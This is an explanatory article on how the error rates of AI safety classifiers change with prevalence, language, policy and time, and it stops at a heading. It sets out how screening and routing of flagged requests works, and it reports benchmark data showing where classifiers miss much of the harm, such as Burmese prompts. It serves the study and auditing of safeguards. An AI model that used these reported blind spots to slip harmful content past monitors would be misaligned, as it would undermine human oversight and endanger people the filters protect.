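# How the error rates of AI safety classifiers vary over time and between groups of inputs

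## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels text entering or leaving an AI system as harmful or harmless under a written policy. The text may be a user's prompt, the AI system's response, or both together (an exchange). Chatbot companies run classifiers alongside the large language model that writes the answers, because training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. Classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The rate of each error depends on the language of the text, the kind of harm, the length of the input and the date, so a classifier's overall accuracy can be high even when it performs badly on part of its traffic.

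### The path of one exchange

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a certain pesticide is toxic. Before the model answers, a classifier reads the prompt and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The operator sets a threshold in advance, and the classifier flags any item that scores above it. This question scores below the threshold, so the system passes it to the model. According to the Anthropic help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block.

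Screening continues while the model writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes how an answer to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can turn into a method for making the substance after several paragraphs. A check on the prompt cannot catch this, and a check on the finished response comes too late because chatbots display their answers as they generate them. The paper's classifier therefore produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). It stops the response when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers and the second catches gradual drift, while a single token scoring between 0.70 and 0.975 does not stop the response.

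Anthropic's first generation of screening, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the pair with a classifier that scores the prompt first and then reads the response, in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. To save money, a cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a stronger one examines only those whose score crosses a threshold. The system then acts on a combination of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the first and 0.45 on the second.

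A false alarm at the low-compute stage uses extra computing time without the user noticing. Readers of published figures therefore need to know which stage a flag rate refers to. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, but Cunningham and colleagues use the term for the share of queries that the whole system refuses.

The operator chooses what happens after a flag. The application can cut the response off, replace the remainder with safe text, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which screens prompts, gives the example of automatically blocking a prompt flagged for cyber abuse with high confidence, while passing a less certain flag for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human queue. Anthropic often sends the request to a weaker model. When its classifiers flag a biology request to Fable 5, the system reruns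 the request on Opus 5 and tells the user. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without rerunning them on another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

### What the classifier reads and where the score comes from

A prompt and its response can deserve opposite labels. As Lenin and colleagues point out, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but a refusal is harmless, and so is a reply about how investigators examine fires. Screening prompts and screening responses are therefore different tasks, even on the same conversations, and an error rate for one does not apply to the other. A classifier may also need the prompt to judge a response. Whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for, so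 some classifiers read the whole exchange.

Safety classifiers also differ in design. A fine-tuned guard model is a language model trained further on labelled examples to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the text with instructions for judging it and outputs a verdict. An activation probe is a small statistical model that takes as input the activations, or internal numerical states, that the chatbot's model already computes while processing the text.

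In a guard model the score comes from the probabilities of the verdict words. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula. If z(unsafe) and z(safe) are the raw values that the model assigns to the two words, the score for harm is

e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

A probe also produces a score, and the operator can set the threshold where the balance of errors seems right. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used prompted models to screen prompts. These models return only a verdict, so the operator has to change their instructions to adjust that balance.

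### Harmful under which policy

"Harmful" in an error rate means harmful under a particular written policy. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. Other operators have quite different policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video gaming forum that might want to flag posts about cheating in the game.

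A traditional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy text, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as part of its input, so developers can revise the policy by editing the text.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) defines a verdict as wrong when it conflicts with the deployer's written policy. Nobody can check this mechanically because the policy is in ordinary language. Testers therefore need a reference label for every item, which is a judgement by people or another model against which they score the classifier. Medical researchers similarly compare a cheap blood test with a biopsy and treat the biopsy as the truth. Reference labels also contain errors, which become a serious problem when auditors estimate how much harmful content the classifier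 misses in live traffic.

### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical test of 200 exchanges, reviewers label 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and 1 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Five rates follow from these counts. The names of the first four come from medicine, but computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

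| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 / 100 | 90% | What share of the harmful exchanges does the classifier flag? |
| Specificity | 99 / 100 | 99% | What share of the harmless exchanges does it let pass? |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 90 / 91 | 98.9% | What share of the flagged exchanges are harmful? |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 99 / 109 | 90.8% | What share of the unflagged exchanges are harmless? |
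| Accuracy | (90 + 99) / 200 | 94.5% | What share of all verdicts match the reference labels? |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that it does not flag. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, here 10%, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 1%.

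The predictive values are calculated along the rows of the table and give the chance that a verdict is correct. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain them through a patient who has just had a positive result and wants to know the chance of actually having the disease. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a queue of flagged exchanges needs the PPV, the share of them that are actually harmful. An operator who wants to know about the traffic that passed needs the NPV, the share of it that is actually harmless. The two values reflect different errors because, as Sandoval and Topcu observe, a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless.

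The false positive rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong. In the table they are nearly the same, at 1 in 100 and 1 in 91, but only because the test contains as many harmful exchanges as harmless ones. The prevalence, which is the share of all items that are harmful, is 50% here. It is far lower in most real traffic, where the same classifier's PPV can be much lower too.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The classifier made ten misses and one wrongful flag, but its accuracy would still be 94.5% if it had made one miss and ten wrongful flags. Many papers on classifiers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Here it is 180/191, or 94.2%. F1 leaves out the 99 harmless exchanges that passed, so, like accuracy, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users are blocked.

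The two errors tend to harm different people. When a classifier misses a request for working malware, the victims are usually people outside the conversation, though when it misses a self-harm request the victim may be the user. Wrongful flags affect users with legitimate requests. The Understanding AI newsletter's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system moved him to a weaker model. A wrongful flag can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has written anything. The effect of a given false positive rate therefore depends on the operator, since it can be a mild nuisance if flagged requests go to a fallback model but leaves users without an answer if they are simply blocked.

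The table also doesn't record when the classifier fires. A streaming classifier, which scores a response as the model writes it, can fire on the opening of a response that would have stayed harmless, or fire after the user has read the harmful part. Lenin and colleagues describe both as additional errors of streaming. In benchmark scoring, though, they count a response as flagged if the classifier fires at any point, so stopping a harmful response late counts as a success. *TRACE* (2026) measures the delay separately, as the position of the first token that crosses the threshold divided by the length of the response.

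### Moving the threshold

Suppose the operator of the classifier in the table lowers its threshold, so that it flags 96 of the harmful exchanges and 6 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 96% and specificity falls from 99% to 94%. Accuracy rises from 94.5% to 95%, although the classifier flags six times as many harmless exchanges as before.

Monaghan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in medical tests, where moving the threshold to improve sensitivity worsens specificity, and vice versa. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the specificity at the same threshold, since a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% sensitivity.

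Developers balance the two error rates in different ways. For one of its comparisons, *TRACE* takes the threshold with the highest sensitivity among those that keep the false positive rate at or below 5% on validation data (examples set aside for tuning), then keeps it fixed for the final test. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary harmless prompts. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method needs no reference labels because it only counts flags, so it does not show how many of those flags are right. With any of these methods, a threshold chosen on one body of text can give quite different error rates on another.

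### Strata and shifts

Testers find such differences by computing the rates separately for each stratum, a group of items such as one language, one harm category or one month. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports which part of its policy a flagged prompt falls under, so a team can audit misses and false alarms for each family of harms. Kramár and colleagues keep separate error rates for short prompts, long prompts and multi-turn conversations. Each stratum has its own two-by-two table, and the rates are imprecise when the stratum is small. If it contains only ten harmful items, one more miss lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points.

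Three other kinds of change can happen over time, and each affects the 200-exchange table differently. A prevalence shift is a change in how common harm is, while harmful and harmless items each look as before. Only the column totals change, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the predictive values move. An input shift is a change in the kinds of items that arrive, while the labelling rule stays the same. For instance, users may start pasting in long documents, and the classifier may then catch more or less than 90% of the harmful column. A policy shift is a change in what counts as harmful. It moves items from one column to the other, so error rates can jump suddenly even though neither the classifier nor the traffic has changed.

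Statisticians have older names for all of these. "Label shift" and "prior probability shift" mean the same as prevalence shift, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) and much other work call input shift "covariate shift", and policy shift is a form of concept shift. If X is the item and Y is its label, a prevalence shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), an input shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), and a policy shift changes P(Y|X).

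Live traffic usually shows more than one kind of shift at a time. When a new way of disguising harmful requests spreads among users, the items look different and a larger share of them is harmful. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that policy shift is the hardest kind to prepare for, because the classifier could not have learned about the change from its data. Most tests do not try to measure policy shift. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that developers typically train and test under a single fixed definition of harm.

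## What the arithmetic of rare harm and mixed groups shows

In the test of 200 exchanges, 98.9% of the classifier's flags were correct. That figure depended on half of the exchanges being harmful, so to estimate how often flags are correct in live traffic, a reader also needs to know what share of that traffic is harmful.

### From error rates to predictive values

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. Out of N exchanges, πN are harmful and the classifier flags Se × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)N of those. The PPV is the harmful flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

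PPV = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)]

The same steps for the unflagged exchanges give

NPV = (1 − π) × Sp / [(1 − π) × Sp + π × (1 − Se)]

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag. People often confuse these two probabilities. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor whose detector flags an essay as AI-generated. The detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of them and about 495 human essays, so the PPV is about 16%. If half of the essays are AI-written, the same detector has a PPV of 95%.

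Doctors often use a version of the rule that is easier to calculate mentally. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the positive likelihood ratio as sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the ratio is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the flag, they are still only 90 to 999 after it.

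### One million exchanges

Suppose an operator runs this classifier on 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The PPV is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven in every twelve flags are wrong. Accuracy is 98.99%. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it would be right about all 999,000 harmless exchanges. If harm is ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, the same classifier catches 90 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so its PPV falls to 0.9%.

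At these prevalences, the false positive rate affects the PPV far more than the sensitivity does. With 1,000 harmful exchanges in the million, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would raise the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. As a rough rule, about half of the flags are correct when the false positive rate roughly equals the prevalence.

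Stefan Axelsson raised this problem in computer security in 2000, arguing that network intrusion detectors need a very low false alarm rate because intrusions are so rare. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates around 1 in 100, and a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms in practice than its developers expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate. They recommend that such a system filter its hits or avoid raising alerts directly, and they warn that lowering the false alarm rate further risks more misses.

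The prevalence of harm depends on the policy and the users. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can tell that an AI agent's plan is heading towards something unethical, uses 8% as a realistic prevalence, based on studies of malicious queries to chatbots. The paper describes this as only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. Even at 8%, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 44%, meaning that more than half of its flags would be wrong. The prevalence would presumably be far lower for a classifier that screens only for help with chemical weapons.

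The flag rate is also a poor guide to how much harm there is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write it as

flag rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

The flag rate in the million exchanges is 1.09%, about eleven times the true prevalence of harm. If the amount of harm doubled, the flag rate would rise only to 1.18%, a change an operator could easily mistake for noise.

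The NPV stays high however many harmful exchanges the classifier misses, because the missed exchanges are few compared with the harmless ones. Here it is 99.99%, and it would still be 99.95% if sensitivity fell to 50%. An operator who wants to estimate sensitivity therefore has to look for missed exchanges by labeling samples of unflagged traffic.

A report may also give misses as a share of all traffic. That share equals π × (1 − Se), which is 0.01% in the example, against a false negative rate of 10%. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers that moderate human comments, reports both figures. Readers can check such tables because misses as a share of all comments, divided by the false negative rate, should equal the prevalence. The original classifier missed 15.5% of toxic comments, and these misses were 7.7% of all comments, which implies that about half of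 the comments were toxic. For one retrained version the figures are 15.0% and 5.0%, which implies a third. Xin and colleagues report testing both versions on the same comments, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

### Averages over mixed groups

A single sensitivity figure for all traffic is an average over strata. If stratum k contains H_k harmful items and the classifier catches a share Se_k of them, it catches the sum of H_k × Se_k in total. Dividing by the total number of harmful items, H, gives

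Se = Σ (H_k / H) × Se_k

Each stratum therefore counts in proportion to its share of the harm. Its share of the traffic doesn't matter.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges are in a language that the classifier's training data covers well, and the classifier catches 855 of them (95%). The other 100 are in a poorly covered language, and it catches 45 of those (45%). Overall it catches 900, which is the 90% in the example. Now suppose the mix shifts until each language accounts for 500 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. The classifier catches 475 in the first language and 225 in the second, so overall sensitivity drops to 70% even though its sensitivity in each language has not changed.

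Overall sensitivity can also stay the same while sensitivity for one group falls sharply. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier, and sensitivity rises from 95% to 98% in the well-covered language but falls from 45% to 18% in the other. With the original split of 900 and 100 harmful inputs, the classifier catches 882 in the first language and 18 in the second, so overall sensitivity is again 90%. Even if it caught nothing in the smaller group and stayed at 95% in the larger one, overall sensitivity would only fall to 85.5%.

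Changing the weights can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a new version catches 97% of harmful items in one language and 50% in the other, which is better than the original in both. If its test contains 500 harmful items in each language, it scores 73.5% overall and looks worse than the old version, which scored 90%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An analyst can compare two months or two versions fairly by applying the same weights to both.

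Overall specificity is an average too, but it weights each stratum by its share of the harmless traffic. Suppose the poorly covered language makes up 2% of harmless exchanges, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges in that language and 0.8% in the other. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, so the published figure barely reflects the much higher rate for users of the smaller language.

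### What each kind of shift does to the rates

The table shows how each shift on its own affects a classifier that has a fixed threshold, makes both kinds of error, and flags a larger share of harmful items than of harmless ones.

| Rate | Prevalence shift | Input shift | Policy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Specificity | No change | Can change | Can change |
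| PPV | Rises as harm becomes more common | Can change | Can change |
| NPV | Falls as harm becomes more common | Can change | Can change |
| Accuracy | Changes unless sensitivity equals specificity | Can change | Can change |
| Flag rate | Rises as harm becomes more common | Can change | No change |

The prevalence column follows directly from the formulas, with π changing and Se and Sp fixed. An operator who knows the new prevalence can therefore correct for the change. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' rule to replace the old prevalence in each score with the new one. Suppose that on a test set that was half harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponded to a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a 0.9% chance.

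A prevalence shift inside one stratum isn't a pure prevalence shift for the traffic as a whole. In the two-language example, harmful requests within each language looked the same as before, but a larger share of all harmful requests was in the poorly covered language, so overall sensitivity could fall.

Input shift need not change any particular rate, and the changes it does cause can mislead. Suppose another million exchanges arrive, all of them arithmetic homework that the classifier never flags. The false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the classifier still flags the same exchanges, including 9,990 harmless ones, so the PPV does not change. Errors can also grow while the flag rate barely changes. Between the earlier and later comments that Xin and colleagues studied, the share that their classifier called toxic fell by 0.1 percentage points, while the toxic comments it missed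 rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments.

Policy shift doesn't change the flag rate, because the traffic and the classifier stay the same. Suppose the operator widens the policy so that another 1,000 of the million exchanges count as harmful, and the classifier flags 10 of them. It now catches 910 of 2,000 harmful exchanges. Sensitivity has halved to 45.5%, while specificity is still 99%. Someone who looked only at the flags would notice almost no difference, because the PPV is almost unchanged at 8.4%.

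It can be difficult to tell which shift has happened. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that the mix of incoming items can change only if the prevalence changes or if harmful or harmless items start to look different. The definitions also overlap. If an item's text determines whether it is harmful, then a rise in the number of harmful items, while harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, is both a prevalence shift and an input shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts, so an analyst needs outside knowledge about what caused the change.

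*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that a pure prevalence shift is a reasonable assumption when an item's class causes its features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic there are more patients, but their symptoms are much like those of earlier patients. Safety classifiers fit this pattern less well. A user's intention does shape the prompt, but reviewers apply the policy to the finished text, so the label depends on the features. Users can also change their wording once they learn what the classifier blocks. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, the two pure cases have attracted so much research because they are relatively easy to treat mathematically.

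### When sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence

Many guides to classifiers and medical tests treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test. Collot and colleagues, for example, recommend metrics built on these two rates because they stay stable across datasets with different proportions of harmful items. In a pure prevalence shift, the two rates stay the same by definition. Since the 1970s, medical researchers have studied whether real changes in prevalence are ever that pure.

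Usher-Smith and colleagues call the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients the spectrum effect. They trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test works in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only if people either clearly have the disease or clearly do not (or the test is perfect), and if the test is equally likely to misclassify the sick and the healthy. They consider these conditions rare.

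This happens because most diseases are matters of degree. Diabetes, for example, means a fasting glucose level above a cut-off of 7.0 mmol/L, and any measurement of glucose contains some error. The test therefore mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated populations with different average levels. When the average is low, few people have the disease and most of those who do are only just above the cut-off, so the test misses many of them. Most healthy people are far below the cut-off, so false positives are rare. As prevalence fell in the simulation, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30 percentage points over the range.

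Sensitivity and specificity depend on how many people are near the cut-off as well as on prevalence. In another simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave the population two separate clusters, with few people near the cut-off. With 20% of people diseased, sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the population with a single cluster. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* similarly finds that, at a prevalence of 50%, a sample of very sick and very healthy people can give accuracy close to 100%, while a sample of borderline cases gives much lower accuracy.

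This can change what a doctor should conclude from a positive result. In a hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. The doctor expects 10% of his own patients to have an infection. With the first study's figures, he would calculate a 78% chance of infection after a positive result. With the second study's figures, he would calculate 50%. Even with the right prevalence, Bayes' rule can still give a wrong probability if the sensitivity and specificity were measured in a different kind of patient.

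The largest body of evidence comes from *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Within each group of comparable studies, it compared the quarter with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of correctly identifying a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. With these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

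These are associations, and Murad and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Prevalence may stand in for severity, since specialist clinics see both more cases and sicker patients. Errors in the reference standard could produce a similar pattern. The rates may also depend on prevalence only in the study samples, and not in whole populations. Someone who wants to reuse a published figure faces much the same practical difficulty under each explanation.

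According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, specificity depends on which other conditions the patients without the disease have, and sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. For a safety classifier, the other conditions correspond to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a security researcher's question about malware, and severity corresponds to how blatant the harm is. A benchmark that pairs openly harmful prompts with small talk will make a classifier look better than it is on ordinary traffic, while one full of deliberately tricky harmless prompts will make its specificity look worse.

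Murad and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with prevalence, but this may not hold for AI safety classifiers. In medicine, cases tend to be more obvious where a disease is more common. If a new way to disguise harmful requests spreads among a chatbot's users, however, sensitivity would fall as prevalence rises.

Some variation between groups does not show up in the predictive values. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. They call it a spectrum effect when sensitivity or specificity differs between subgroups, and a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios differ too, so that a positive result means something different. A patient's papillomavirus result, her age and the study setting all affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all three affected the likelihood ratios.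 This distinction suits a doctor interpreting one patient's result, but it is less suitable for judging a safety classifier. Suppose the classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate in one language, and 45% and 0.5% in another. The positive likelihood ratio is 90 in both, so if harm is equally common in the two languages, reviewers will find the same share of correct flags in each queue. Yet the classifier misses 10% of the harm in the first language and 55% in the second.

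### What single-number metrics hide

Developers like to rank classifiers by one number. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), for example, gives F1 scores as its main results and puts the false positive and false negative rates in an appendix. F1 is calculated partly from the PPV, so it changes with prevalence. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity had an F1 of 94.2% in the test of 200 exchanges but only 15.1% on the million exchanges.

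Published results show the same pattern. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well language models pick out harmful sentences. On sentences from the Jigsaw toxic-comment data, LLaMA-3 had an F1 of 44 when harmful sentences were the minority and 86 when harmful and harmless sentences were equally common. The paper prefers macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones, on the grounds that it is fair to both classes. Macro-F1 was less sensitive to prevalence here, but it still rose from 63 to 84.

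A classifier can also score well on F1 by flagging everything. On a test set that is half harmful, it would have 100% sensitivity and a PPV of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. In *PreAct-Bench*, the small model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it was probably flagging almost every plan. It still ranked above GPT-4o, which averaged 0.613, and three purpose-built guard models, which averaged 0.261 or less. When the paper recalculated PPV for a prevalence of 8%, GPT-4o's was 100% in four of the five areas. In those areas, GPT-4o raised no false alarms but missed between 50% and 71% of the unethical plans.

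Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). It doesn't change when only prevalence changes, and a classifier that flags nothing gets only 50%. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a "judge", a classifier that measures how often different AI models break a policy. The difference between two models' flag rates equals the true difference in how often they break the policy multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences the least. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. This reasoning depends on the judge's error rates being the same for every model it scores.

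When a judge is used to block users' requests, the number of false alarms it raises for each violation it catches also matters. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items with a prevalence of 8.3%. Judge A has 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and Judge B has 57% and 92%. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, which is four for each extra catch. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, A would raise about 370 extra false alarms for each extra catch, yet its lead in balanced accuracy would be the same. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have more false positives, and they advise looking at the separate error rates too. A weighted error score, like the one Kramár and colleagues use for their probes, at least makes the weight given to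 a false alarm explicit.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most of that area lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept. For example, one classifier might catch 90% of harm at a 1% false positive rate but reach 100% only when it flags everything. Another might catch 30% at a 1% false positive rate but reach 100% at 14.3%. If straight lines join these points, both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.945, yet the first catches three times as much harm for an operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

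AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a change in users' writing style raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the classifier could flag many more harmless exchanges at the operator's existing threshold.

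## What labelled tests show across languages and dialects

A change of language can shift a classifier's scores in the same way. Suppose a classifier scores every Thai prompt slightly lower than its English version. It still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but at the operator's English threshold it misses more harmful prompts and raises fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for Thai would fix this. But if the classifier handles another language so poorly that harmful and harmless prompts get similar scores, moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

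If a classifier misses more harm in Hindi than in English and also raises more false alarms, no Hindi threshold can match both English rates, because no change of threshold lowers both errors. If one rate is higher and the other lower, the scores may have shifted, but the classifier may also be worse at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. AUROC can help to tell these cases apart.

### The same prompts in eight languages

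*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 classifiers in English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia. One part of the benchmark uses 600 English prompts, each with a response, from three existing datasets. Google's translation system translated them into Tamil, Thai, Tagalog, Malay, Indonesian, Burmese and Vietnamese, and speakers of each language edited the translations. Every language has the same 349 harmful and 251 harmless prompts, so a difference in a classifier's results between two languages cannot come from a different mix of content.

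The paper gives F1 and the false positive rate for each language. The share of harmful prompts that the classifier missed can be calculated from these two figures and the counts above. The paper also gives the AUPRC, which measures how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. It is the area under a curve that plots PPV against sensitivity as the threshold changes. A classifier that guessed at random would have an AUPRC of about 58% here, the share of prompts that are harmful. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful prompts missed, the false positive rate and the AUPRC, all in per cent.

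| Classifier | English | Thai | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43 / 14 / 86 | 52 / 9 / 85 | 79 / 8 / 75 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 21 / 12 / 94 | 29 / 12 / 92 | 43 / 11 / 86 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 10 / 33 / 91 | 22 / 35 / 86 | 87 / 13 / 57 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 46 / 5 / 88 | 64 / 5 / 83 | 100 / 0 / 58 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3 / 44 / 89 | 3 / 51 / 89 | 3 / 71 / 85 |

ShieldGemma ranks Thai prompts almost as well as English ones, but it misses more harmful prompts and raises fewer false alarms in Thai. Its Thai scores seem to be mostly just shifted down, so a lower threshold for Thai should bring its results close to those for English.

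By contrast, PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B flagged 13% of the harmful prompts in Burmese and 13% of the harmless ones, which is what random guessing would produce. PolyGuard's 17 languages include Thai but not Burmese. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 600 Burmese prompts, and it also ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones no better than chance. Because it missed every harmful prompt, its false positive rate of zero is not evidence that it treats Burmese speakers better than others.

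Many results fall between these two. LlamaGuard-3 8B has a false positive rate between 11% and 15% in all eight languages, but it misses 21% of harmful prompts in English, 26% to 31% in six of the other languages, and 43% in Burmese. It also ranks prompts by harmfulness less accurately in Burmese, so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed harmful prompts but give Burmese speakers more false alarms than English speakers face.

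Tasawong and colleagues also varied the threshold, though not separately for each language. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. Changing the threshold had almost no effect on Gemma-3 27B, a prompted language model. Its AUPRC suggests that a higher threshold could cut its 71% false positive rate in Burmese, but this may not work if nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1.

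The study didn't try separate thresholds, so their benefit is an inference from the ranking figures. An operator who wanted them would need labelled harmful and harmless prompts in every language. The system would also have to identify each prompt's language, which is harder when users mix two languages or write one in the script of another.

### Hate speech in eleven languages

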